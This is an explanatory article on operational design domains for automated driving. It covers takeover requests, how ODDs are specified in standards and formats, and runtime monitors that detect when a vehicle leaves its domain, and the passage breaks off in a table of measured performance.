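# Operational design domains and takeover requests in automated driving

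## What an operational design domain is and who takes over at its edge

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, speed, weather, light and traffic conditions for which engineers design a driving automation system. Nobody has shown that the system drives safely outside those conditions, so either a person must resume driving or the vehicle must stop. How this change of control works varies between kinds of system and depends largely on whether the person in the driver's seat was already watching the road.

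Suppose a driver in slow traffic on a German motorway switches on an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, and opens a newspaper. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow such systems. Mercedes-Benz, the first manufacturer to make use of the change, listed reading, online shopping and streaming videos among the things a driver could do while its Drive Pilot system drove.

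Cones close the right-hand lane some way ahead. Drive Pilot's domain excluded roadworks. On American freeways, Mercedes-Benz also required clear lane markings, moderate to heavy traffic moving at under 40 miles an hour, daylight, clear weather and a driver visible to the in-car camera. When the car's sensors detect the cones, it issues a takeover request, using a light and a warning tone to signal that the driver must resume driving. The driver puts the paper down, looks up, takes the wheel and steers into the open lane. If the driver had been too ill to respond, the prompts would have become more urgent and the car would then have braked to a standstill, as Mercedes-Benz described for Drive Pilot.

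### Who watches the road and who acts

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a recommended practice known to engineers as J3016, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (wherever a typical human driver could manage). The only distinctions in the taxonomy that matter at the edge of an ODD are who watches the road and who acts when the system cannot continue.

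| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial automation) | The driver, throughout | The driver, immediately, with or without a warning |
| 3 (conditional automation) | The system | The fallback user, after a takeover request |
| 4 (high automation) | The system | The system, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop |

A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of the events on the road, so the driver has to handle the rest. Under the UN rules for such systems, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, only an ADS (Levels 3 to 5) may let the driver disengage from driving, because only an ADS can by definition manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD.

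At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat becomes the fallback user, who may look away but must be ready to take over. SAE International calls the necessary state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring. A fallback user reading a newspaper need not check the road or the system but must respond to a takeover request, much as a person can notice a telephone ringing without watching it.

Level 4 removes that duty. A Level 4 motorway system may alert the person in the driver's seat that the motorway is about to end, but if they sleep through the alert, the system stops the vehicle by itself. SAE International therefore does not class the alert as a takeover request. A Level 5 system would have no ODD to leave, although it would also have to pull over in a white-out or a flood.

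These levels describe intended roles. A manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International accepts that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. Under these definitions, a fallback user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback user. The taxonomy therefore specifies who should act when the cones appear, but experiments and crash records are needed to establish whether a person who has spent twenty minutes with a newspaper can do so in time and well.

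### What counts as leaving the domain

SAE International defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Each feature has only one ODD, which may combine many conditions, and the feature works as designed only while all of them hold. If a feature requires heavy traffic, good light, a suitable motorway and no lane closures, a closed lane is enough to put it outside its ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, repeats the SAE definition and refers readers to a separate specification, PAS 1883, for how to describe a domain in detail.

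The manufacturer sets the limits of an operational design domain (ODD). In *Defining the operating environment*, safety guidance from the University of York, Hawkins traces those limits to what the vehicle can perceive and what it can do. Low sun can blind a camera, for example, and ice lengthens the stopping distance. SAE International adds that commercial considerations, such as expected revenue or the manufacturer's appetite for risk, may also shape an ODD, so it does not always match what the technology can manage.

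An ODD exit is the moment when actual conditions stop meeting the ODD, whether or not the system detects the change. SAE International's wording is looser because it leaves the system to determine when a change in conditions requires somebody to take over. In one of its examples, a Level 3 system that needs clearly visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. The system continues for a while using a digital map and the car in front, and issues a takeover request only when the lines disappear for longer. SAE International does not necessarily count the first gap as an exit. That is sensible for a patch of worn paint, but as a general definition it would mean that an exit the system failed to detect was not an exit. Defining an exit by the actual conditions avoids this problem, but whoever writes the ODD must then specify how long a gap in the lines is tolerable.

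A component can also fail while the road still meets every condition of the operational design domain. If a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 car, the system slows down, issues a takeover request and keeps driving for several seconds so that the fallback user can take over in an orderly way. Some failures need no request. SAE International expects the fallback user to respond to a burst tyre because the user can feel the car pull to one side. It does not expect the user to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror, which doesn't affect the system's driving.

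A car can meet a difficult situation without leaving its ODD, and the ADS must not rely on a user who is reading a newspaper to handle the emergency. If another driver swerves in front of the car, Drive Pilot brakes or takes evasive action within its lane, according to the Mercedes-Benz operator's manual. SAE International counts such responses as normal operation, however little time there is. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic, likewise requires the system to keep operating after an emergency manoeuvre.

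The system's design determines whether a difficult situation falls outside its operational design domain. In SAE International's example of a Level 3 traffic-jam system, the system issues a takeover request when there is a crash scene ahead. A more capable system might steer around the wreckage without involving the driver.

### From the limit to a handover or a stop

A Level 3 handover follows a fixed order. The system detects an approaching limit and issues a takeover request, which SAE International calls a request to intervene and UN regulators call a transition demand. The driver responds by moving the wheel or pedals, and some time later is driving steadily again. If the driver does not respond, the system or the vehicle brings the car to a stop.

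Two intervals lie along this line, and both start at the request. The time budget runs from the request to the point at which the system reaches its limit. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input. For a fixed obstacle and a steady speed, the budget is simple to work out:

time budget = distance to the limit at the moment of the request ÷ speed

Suppose the car in the jam is moving at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, and issues its request 150 metres before the cones. The time budget is just under 11 seconds. A driver who first touches the wheel or brake after 5 seconds has about 6 left to see which lane is open, check the mirror and merge. If the sensors had detected the cones only at 60 metres, the budget would have been just over 4 seconds, too short for that driver. At 30 km/h, the same distance would have given about 7 seconds. This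 is one reason a system may slow down while it waits for the driver, as the United Nations allows. Any delay between detecting the cones and issuing the request shortens the budget by the same amount.

Takeover time ends with the driver's first input. Takeover quality is a separate measure of how safely and steadily the person drives after resuming control. A quick takeover can be a poor one, as when a driver grabs the wheel within two seconds but steers into a lane occupied by another car.

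The system must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and SAE International expects a Level 3 system to do so for at least several seconds after the request. Under the United Nations' rules for automated lane keeping, the car's own screens must stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the request begins, and the warnings must escalate if the driver does nothing. If the driver responds by putting a hand on the wheel, automated control ends only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. To leave no doubt that the person is now driving, the car may not switch automatically to a lesser form of continuous assistance when the ADS turns off, although it may withdraw its steering support gradually.

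If nobody takes over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the system brings it to a stop. UN rules require the system to choose the stopping place that minimises risk in the circumstances. This may be a hard shoulder if the system can change lanes, or otherwise the car's own lane. The hazard lights come on, and braking should normally not exceed 4 metres per second squared, except in an emergency stop. The driver can still intervene until the car has stopped. The rules also set a minimum wait before the manoeuvre may begin, except in severe failures.

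This safety net comes from regulation rather than from the definition of Level 3. Under SAE International's taxonomy, a Level 3 system may be able to reach a clear shoulder by itself but unable to stop safely by itself elsewhere. The vehicle may have a separate function that stops it in its lane, but the taxonomy does not require one. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published in July 2026, requires a Level 3 system to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over, and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, and its officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The manoeuvre limits the damage from a failed handover but is not a good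 substitute for a successful one, because a car stopped in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it.

### Planned exits, detected exits and silent failures

How much of this sequence takes place depends on what the system knows about the limit, and when.

In a planned exit, the system can identify the limit in advance. The usual example is the junction where the route leaves the motorway. The United Nations requires the takeover request to come early enough that the car will stop before the junction if the driver never responds. Since the system can use its map to locate the junction long before reaching it, designers can largely choose the time budget.

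An unplanned exit that the system detects leaves the driver less time to take over. The limit was unknown when the driver switched the system on, and the system must issue the request upon detection, so the time available depends on how far ahead the sensors can recognise the problem. The United Nations defines unplanned events as unknown in advance but very likely to happen. The roadworks in the jam are one example, and the UN also lists bad weather, missing lane markings, approaching emergency vehicles and a load falling from a lorry. Engineers can anticipate such events, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation in which its system will issue a request.

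A silent failure occurs when the system reaches or passes its limit without requesting a takeover. This can happen even when the ODD is correct. For example, the domain may exclude roadworks, but the software mistakes a few toppled cones for roadside rubbish and drives on. It can also happen because the ODD omits a relevant condition. Hawkins warns that developers may never consider such a condition when they assess the vehicle's safety, which may lead to unanticipated hazards. The car is then formally still inside its domain, because every condition the system checks is met, even though the system cannot cope.

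Novelty matters most in silent failures, where the system does not request a takeover because it has not recognised its limit. The United Nations requires an automated lane keeping system to recognise all situations in which it must return control, but this requirement does not ensure that the system can do so. The duty to warn of an unplanned event starts only when the system detects it, and an event unlike any that the engineers listed or tested is least likely to trigger a request. Requiring a longer warning time would not help if the system never detects the event.

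When the car issues no takeover request, takeover time has to be measured from the critical event itself, such as the moment the car fails to slow for an obstacle. This is normal at Level 2, where the system may miss things without warning and the driver is there to catch them. At Level 3, however, the driver is allowed to look away from the road. A driver who is reading can feel a burst tyre through the seat and the steering, but will notice cones that the software has failed to recognise only by happening to look up.

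## How an operational design domain is written down

Engineers write an ODD as a set of statements that allow or exclude particular conditions and set limits on those that vary by degree. A manufacturer uses these statements to plan tests and to tell buyers what a system can do. A city council might include them in a tender for driverless shuttles.

Khastgir (2020) drew up a common list of headings for BSI, which published it as PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. That list informed the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023), which applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems. BSI (2025) has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to applying ISO 34503.

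### Three classes of condition

Both standards sort conditions into three classes.

| Class | Typical attributes | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road type, lane width and markings, surface, junctions, tunnels, roadworks | Lanes at least 3.7 m wide |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, fog and dust, light, data and positioning signals | Rain up to 10 mm an hour |
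| Dynamic elements | Density and type of traffic, emergency vehicles, the vehicle's own speed | Speed up to 60 km/h |

Scenery means anything with a fixed location, even if its state changes. A bridge that opens for ships therefore counts as scenery in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of the international standard.

Each attribute divides into narrower ones. Khastgir suggests five bands for rain, from light (under 2.5 mm an hour) to cloudburst (over 100 mm an hour), and treats illumination above 2,000 lux as day and below 1 lux as night. An ODD can stop at any level of detail, but allowing a broad attribute also allows everything under it. An ODD that allows rain therefore allows cloudbursts, so the ODD for a system that can handle only light rain must specify that limit.

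A weather limit needs more than a number to be precise. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires ODD writers to state the period and area over which they average it. A car may still meet a burst much heavier than the average. Fog limits are given as visibility, which describes human sight, so a limit of 500 metres applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, such as cameras, and is little guide to what a radar can detect.

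### Allowing, excluding and attaching conditions

The simplest ODD is a checklist with a yes, a no or a limit beside each attribute. Khastgir points out that a checklist may fail to capture dependencies. In one of his examples, the system may use motorways but not in rain, which a "yes" beside "motorways" cannot express. He therefore also writes the ODD in sentences of the form "we allow" and "we do not allow", with a list of exceptions at the end.

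ISO's draft allows inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. A conditional statement might set a top speed of 70 km/h on dry roads and 40 km/h in rain. Authors can also add a time limit, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. A similar limit would define how long a system may drive past faded lane lines before it counts as outside its domain.

The people writing a definition also need to agree on how to treat conditions it does not mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a restrictive definition, which includes only the conditions it names, from a permissive one, which includes everything it does not exclude. Khastgir, for example, describes a trial in the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park twice, once as a checklist and once in sentences. The checklist rules out potholes, but the sentences do not mention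 them, so a reader who took the definition as permissive would let the vehicle drive over them. The checklist also limits snow and standing water to small depths, and the sentences lack that limit under either reading.

### The conditions where the vehicle will be used

The target operational domain is the set of real conditions that a system may encounter where people use it, and BSI (2023) notes that these may include conditions outside the ODD. If a commuter's motorway route passes through a tunnel and the winter drive home is after dark, the tunnel and the darkness belong to the target domain whether or not the car can handle them.

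The target domain nearly always exceeds the ODD, because manufacturers set the limits of their systems but can't control the weather or roadworks. According to ISO's draft, no ODD will in practice cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain. The size of this gap largely determines how often the driver will find the system unavailable or receive a takeover request.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames vague definitions for many misunderstandings about ODDs, and argues that people coined numerous terms because there was no separate one for the real conditions. Distinguishing the ODD from the real conditions is useful in practice. The University of Warwick, which led work on a shared language for ODDs, expects authorities to use that language to find out whether a vehicle may drive in their area.

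### A motorway system written out

Mercedes-Benz has published enough about Drive Pilot to write out most of its ODD. The conditions below come from the owner's manual for the version that drives at up to 60 km/h. The last column draws on *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), a Mercedes-Benz safety document whose text dates from 2019, before the system went on sale.

| Class | Statement | Measurable on board? |
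|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Allow motorways with separated carriageways and at least two lanes | Partly: the car measures its position and looks up the road on a map |
| Scenery | Allow only approved sections of road | Partly: position and map, with updates over a data connection |
| Scenery | Allow only lanes with detectable markings | Yes |
| Scenery | Exclude tunnels | Partly: position and map |
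| Scenery | Exclude roadworks | Yes, with help from traffic reports |
| Environmental conditions | Exclude darkness | Yes |
| Environmental conditions | Exclude rain and other precipitation | Yes, for example with a road-moisture sensor |
| Environmental conditions | Exclude low outside temperatures | Yes |
| Dynamic elements | Allow speeds up to 60 km/h | Yes |
| Dynamic elements | Require a vehicle in front that is neither too far away nor too wide | Yes |
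| Dynamic elements | Exclude approaching emergency vehicles with sirens or lights on | Yes, with microphones and cameras |

The entries marked "partly" depend on two independent ways of finding the car's position. One uses satellite signals with live corrections. The other compares signs, poles and guardrails detected by the sensors with their places on the map. The road type and the approved limits still come from the map, so an outdated map can give the wrong road type or limits even when the car's position is accurate to within centimetres.

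Mercedes-Benz's manual gives figures for speed and the number of lanes, but not for how dark, cold or wet it has to be before the system refuses to start. ISO's draft requires an objective measure for every attribute. The software must contain some thresholds for these conditions, since it refuses to start when they are not met, but a driver reading the manual cannot tell whether light drizzle is inside the domain.

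The manual lists further reasons why Drive Pilot may be unavailable, including a dirty sensor, a roof rack and a camera that cannot detect the driver's eyes. Not all of these belong in an ODD. ISO's draft leaves the driver's role out of the ODD's definition but requires the definition to be clear enough for a driver to use.

In a newer version, the conditions depend on one another. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) announced approval to drive at up to 95 km/h on German motorways. In flowing traffic, the car must be in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle, according to Automotive World, while the earlier option for dense traffic and jams remains. A checklist with separate entries for speed, lane and traffic density would not show how they are linked. Mercedes-Benz gives the coverage as the whole 13,191 km autobahn network, "under certain conditions", so the other conditions still determine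 where the system will work at a given hour. Existing cars needed only new software, so two otherwise identical cars can have different ODDs.

A full ISO description can be too detailed for comparing products. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) reduces an ODD to six short codes for country, road users, road type, environment, speed and anything else. In this notation, the 60 km/h Drive Pilot would be roughly DE | P | H | LD | v3 | vehicle ahead: Germany, no vulnerable road users, motorways without roadworks, dry daylight, and speeds below 60 km/h. The notation is convenient but coarse. P excludes vulnerable road users, but ISO's draft counts motorcyclists among them, and motorcyclists use motorways. The next speed band runs up to 130 km/h, so the notation would not distinguish the 95 km/h Drive Pilot from a version that drove at 120 km/h.

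### Formats that software can check

Skoglund and colleagues note that the existing standards rely on natural language and provide no standard way to exchange an ODD between programs. ASAM (2025), an industry standards association, released OpenODD 1.0.0 in April 2025 to fill this gap. It supplies a common data model and represents an ODD as a spreadsheet, as a structured text file in the YAML format, or in a language engineers already use to describe test scenarios. Software can convert an ODD between these forms. The same model can also describe the target domain and the conditions at a given moment, so a program can compare them with the ODD.

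Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO headings as templates in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. An engineer fills in a template, and the software rejects missing or out-of-range values. For example, the template has no default for the side of the road on which traffic drives, so the engineer has to choose one. The software then exports the result in a standard data format or as a tree diagram for reviewers.

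Such a check can confirm that an ODD is complete and consistent with its template, but not that the ODD's limits are right for the vehicle. In the published example, the template accepts lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, a range chosen for illustration, so it would reject the 3.7-metre lanes in Khastgir's checklist.

### Deriving the limits from data

In all these formats, experts decide the limits before the system has done much driving. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider this workable for single attributes but nearly impossible for many of the relationships between attributes, especially those that depend on weather. Their method calculates the domain afterwards from recorded conditions.

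Each record becomes a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, such as speed and rainfall. Around each point the method places a smooth bump, called a kernel, whose height is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new set of conditions *x*, the heights α₁(*x*), α₂(*x*) and so on combine into a single score:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

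The conditions are inside the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and *x* lies near two records whose bumps are each 0.6 high at *x*. The score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so *x* is inside. If only one of those records were nearby, the score would be 0.6 and *x* would be outside. Engineers set the threshold using records held back from the calculation and a stated limit on how many acceptable conditions the method may wrongly exclude. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks the bump that contributes most and repeats this until the score is low enough.

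The advantage of the kernels is that they can exclude combinations of conditions that separate ranges would allow. If a car was recorded driving at 90 km/h on dry roads and at 40 km/h in heavy rain, a checklist with separate ranges for speed and rain would also allow 90 km/h in heavy rain. The kernels exclude that combination because it was never recorded.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on an aviation problem, so its value for cars has not yet been shown. People must still choose which attributes to record and decide which records count as inside the domain. A record that a car drove in certain conditions is weak evidence that it was safe there.

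### Adding probabilities

An ODD normally states which conditions are allowed but not how common they are. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a way to add these frequencies. The method attaches a probability distribution to an ontology, a structured description of the objects in the domain, their properties and their relations. Engineers specify how often each value occurs and how one attribute affects another, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination of values.

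Wiesbrock argues that a system's measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Suppose an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. With the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, the accuracy is 90.7%. A test set with too many dry days would similarly overstate the performance of a driving system.

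Wiesbrock demonstrates the model on obstacle detection for automatic trains. Applying it to road vehicles would require data on how often each condition occurs on the roads where they drive, and these frequencies would differ between Munich and Phoenix.

### Unlisted conditions and combinations

A list of conditions includes only those its writers thought of. The standards have grown as people noticed gaps. For example, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* adds attributes for motor vehicle type and vulnerable road users to those in ISO 34503. ISO's draft lets writers add their own attributes, but they must first know that an attribute matters.

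Even a complete list would leave the problem of combinations. Khastgir warns developers to consider weather conditions together, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, as well as one by one. For an ODD with 20 attributes that can each take 4 values, the number of combinations is

4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. At one test a second, working through them would take about 35,000 years. One more attribute with four values would quadruple the total.

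Engineers reply that they do not need to test every combination of conditions, because many are impossible, such as an icy road on a hot afternoon, and many others make no difference to the system. Skoglund and colleagues describe the usual practice as leaving out improbable situations once the risk from any omitted hazard is low enough. Under ISO's draft, developers derive scenarios from the ODD, compare the set with the definition to find gaps, and test inside the domain, across its boundary and beyond it.

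Combinatorial testing reduces the number further by covering only the combinations of values within small groups of attributes. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which gives 3,040 cases. A single test covers 190 of them. A set of tests designed to cover pairs can miss a failure that requires rain, low sun and worn lane lines together. Wiesbrock objects that the results also don't show how often the system will fail in use, because the set ignores how common each case is.

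Random sampling avoids the objection that there are too many combinations to test. If engineers draw test cases in proportion to their real frequency, the number they need depends on the failure rate they want to rule out, not on the number of combinations. About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. Lower rates take far more tests to rule out, about 3 million for a rate of one in a million. A system with a low average failure rate can still fail nearly every time in a rare combination.

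An ODD defined by risk can list regions instead of individual conditions. Skoglund and colleagues cite a statistical method by Lee and colleagues that maps geographic regions and includes those where the risk is acceptable. This is the best of these answers to the problem of unlisted attributes because a region's record includes the effects of conditions that no engineer thought to name. However, it works only for conditions that have occurred often enough to show up in the data. For newer conditions, ISO's draft relies on the vehicle to perform a fallback manoeuvre when it leaves its ODD, which it can do only if it detects that it has left.

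## How a vehicle detects that it is leaving its domain

No single instrument measures whether a car is inside its ODD, so the system has to check the written conditions separately, as Drive Pilot does with its map, moisture sensor and cameras, and compare the results with the definition. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that under ISO 34503's default way of writing an ODD, the vehicle needs an exit monitor, which is software that makes this comparison for every condition the definition includes or excludes. Methods differ in what they detect and in how far ahead they detect it, which limits the time budget for a takeover.

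### Maps and geofences

A geofence is a boundary drawn on a digital map. The system checks whether the car is on a stretch of road that the ODD allows. It can use the map to find a tunnel or motorway junction kilometres in advance, so a map is the best method for detecting limits that stay in one place.

Keeping the map up to date is difficult. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls reliably detecting every local change an open problem, and gives the example of a construction site on a university campus for which no accurate map was available.

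A system can look for such changes by comparing the map with its sensor readings. If the painted lines appear two metres from their mapped position, the map may be out of date or the car may have miscalculated its position, and the mismatch alone does not show which. Little public evidence shows how well these comparisons work. *SceneEdited* (2025), which introduces a dataset for this purpose, describes datasets on changes to a map's three-dimensional geometry as rare and often restricted.

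### Weather, light and road surface

A car can measure light directly with a sensor, but it usually has to infer rain and road condition. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) cites a method that classifies road surfaces, including slippery ones, from sound recorded on board, with up to 98% accuracy. It also cites a method that estimates rainfall from surveillance cameras with an average error of 0.89 mm an hour. With an error of that size, a car whose ODD allows only light rain, up to 2.5 mm an hour, could measure 3 mm as 2.1 mm and fail to detect that it has left its domain. Estimating rainfall from a moving car is also harder than from a fixed surveillance camera, because of spray and the changing background.

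Snow is harder to detect. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2022 test by Chang and Walker on 1,000 images from roadside cameras in New York State. Their classifier recognised 95% of the images without snow but only 75% of those with it. A car takes many images in succession, so it has more than one chance to detect snow, but if something about the scene causes an error, the classifier may repeat it in every image.

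Many of these sensors measure conditions where the car already is. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists local fog banks and flash ice among the events that can interrupt an automated journey. A microphone that detects ice from the sound of the tyres does so when the car is already on it, so the time budget is roughly zero. Forecasts and reports from other vehicles can give earlier warning, but they usually cover a wider area than a single bend.

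Conditions can also hover around a limit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a system that requires humidity below 90% and may repeatedly leave and re-enter its domain without detecting the change when humidity is close to that limit. To prevent repeated takeover requests, engineers can require a condition to persist for some seconds before the system reacts, but this delay reduces the driver's time budget.

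### Sensors that check themselves

Self-diagnosis can easily detect a radar that has stopped sending data. A dirty or iced-over camera is harder to detect because it keeps producing pictures. *VALISENS* (2025) measured the effect on an object detector using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened.

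The system needs a threshold at which a camera is too dirty to use, but people don't agree on one. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that different annotators may assign the same patch of dirt to different severity levels, which makes it hard to train software to distinguish between those levels.

A monitor should warn of a problem before the camera becomes useless. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) tested this with twelve kinds of degradation at increasing severity. For the seven that made an object detector fail, the monitor detected the degradation before the failure. However, the study measured this lead in severity rather than seconds. The warning may leave time for a handover when fog thickens gradually, but it will not if mud covers the lens at once.

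Self-diagnosis also misses problems outside the sensor. In one scenario in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a parked vehicle partly hides a stop sign from a car travelling at 30 miles an hour. The car must start braking at least 25.55 metres from the sign to stop in time, but at that distance the software has still not recognised the sign with enough confidence. Self-diagnosis would not detect this problem because the camera is working properly.

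### Monitors on the learned components

Much driving software relies on neural networks, which learn from examples and produce an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in their training data. Engineers add monitors that estimate when those answers are unreliable.

Some monitors estimate the network's uncertainty. One technique, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network several times, switching off random parts of the network each time. Widely scattered answers indicate high uncertainty. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines this estimate with measurements of rain, fog and light for a self-parking car. Both go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to calculate how far to trust the object detector at that moment.

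Their system is a proof of concept with no reported detection rates. It also shows why people should review limits that software has learned. Under the same conditions of light, fog and sun, one rule learned from simulated drives excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain stays below a set level.

Uncertainty estimates miss the mistakes that a neural network makes with high confidence. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong.

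Out-of-distribution detection instead measures how far an input differs from the training data. Dario and colleagues describe a simple version. It calculates four properties of each training image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and flags a new image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, use a more elaborate version that works on the network's internal representation of a scene. They fit a probability density *p* to the representations of the training scenes and give each new scene *x* a novelty score:

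novelty(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*)

The rarer the representation was in training, the higher the score. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

A monitor of this kind can miss an object that the network did not detect. An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognises. If it draws no box around a mattress in the road, a monitor that scores the boxes cannot flag the mattress. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a detector trained on driving images missed many of the unfamiliar objects in the test images, and the usual performance measures did not reveal the problem.

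### Written limits and learned limits

A network's limits depend on the examples it learned from, and Dario and colleagues point out that they may differ from the limits written for the vehicle. A scene may be unlike the training examples even though it meets every written condition, or may closely resemble them while breaking one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. The paper's two examples are in the right-hand column of the table, and the other two are hypothetical.

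| | Familiar to the network | Unfamiliar to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A dry motorway in daylight | A rare European sign that appeared in few training images |
| Outside the ODD | A tunnel, if the ODD excludes tunnels but the training images included them | A Chinese sign |

Dario and colleagues measured the mismatch in software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 64% of an existing set of 12,212 synthetic training images complied with the written limits. They discarded the images that didn't comply, trained a network on most of those that did, and tested it on 2,212 new images. About 20% of the test images broke the limits on the aircraft's position and angle, but the network located the runway correctly in more than three-quarters of these. In another 16% of the test images, the aircraft was within those limits but the network made a mistake.

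The researchers then added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. The check on written limits could not detect these changes, because the aircraft's position readings had not changed. The check on image properties rejected every image with the strongest defocus blur, but caught only about 16% of the network's errors under a moderate frosted-glass blur.

These results support using several kinds of monitor together, although this also rejects many images that the network gets right. Dario and colleagues combined the check on written limits, the check on image properties and a monitor of the network's internal signals. Of the unaltered test images, the combination rejected about half of those on which the network was wrong and 39% of those on which it was right. These figures are for one small network and simple monitors in aviation, so they are not estimates for cars.

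### A safety argument for a truck

A safety argument is a structured set of claims, each supported by evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) sets out part of one for an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs. The truck's ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. When the truck leaves this domain, it must stop by itself with a minimum risk manoeuvre. The argument depends on three claims: the truck classifies each ODD attribute correctly, recognises when it leaves the domain, and then carries out the manoeuvre.

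Loba and colleagues warn that if the truck misclassifies heavy snow as light snow, it could drive in weather it was not designed for without detecting any need to stop. They suggest tracking how often the truck misses snowfall and, if the rate is too high, narrowing the ODD or changing the sensors. This requires an independent record of the weather, since the truck has no record of snowfall it failed to detect.

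A vehicle can fail to detect that it is leaving its ODD even when it measures every attribute correctly. If the ODD sets a lower top speed in light snow than on dry roads, software that checks speed and snow separately will miss an exit that depends on both. The software could also miss an exit if its threshold differs from the written one or if it averages measurements over too long a period.

The response can fail after the truck has recognised that it is leaving its domain. The command to stop may not reach the brakes, or the truck may be unable to find a safe place to stop. Loba and colleagues propose recording how often a manoeuvre, once begun, ends in a safe stop. Their original template included no claim about the response, so they added one for the truck, and they treat the omission as a reason to correct the template itself.

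If each of the three steps worked 99 times in 100 and failures were independent, the whole sequence would work about 97 times in 100. But failures on a real road are unlikely to be independent. Snow that causes classifier errors may also hide the edge of the hard shoulder and lengthen the stopping distance.

The example shows what evidence a manufacturer would need but contains no test results. In a Level 3 car, the system would first issue a takeover request, so the last step would also depend on the driver.

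### Measured performance

Recent tests have examined three parts of the problem: recognising the conditions listed in an ODD, predicting errors by driving software, and predicting collisions.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models, which analyse images according to written instructions, could recognise 232 elements such as road markings, signs and weather. These models let engineers add a new condition by describing it in words, without training a new detector. Advani and colleagues tested monitors on VAD, a neural network that plans a car's path, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. They counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, ran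 Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator and trained a monitor to predict collisions within the next three seconds.

| Study | Test material | Result | Who chose the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ünal and colleagues | 2,320 photographs, ten for each element | Best model recognised 73% | Researchers picked clear examples, mostly in daylight |
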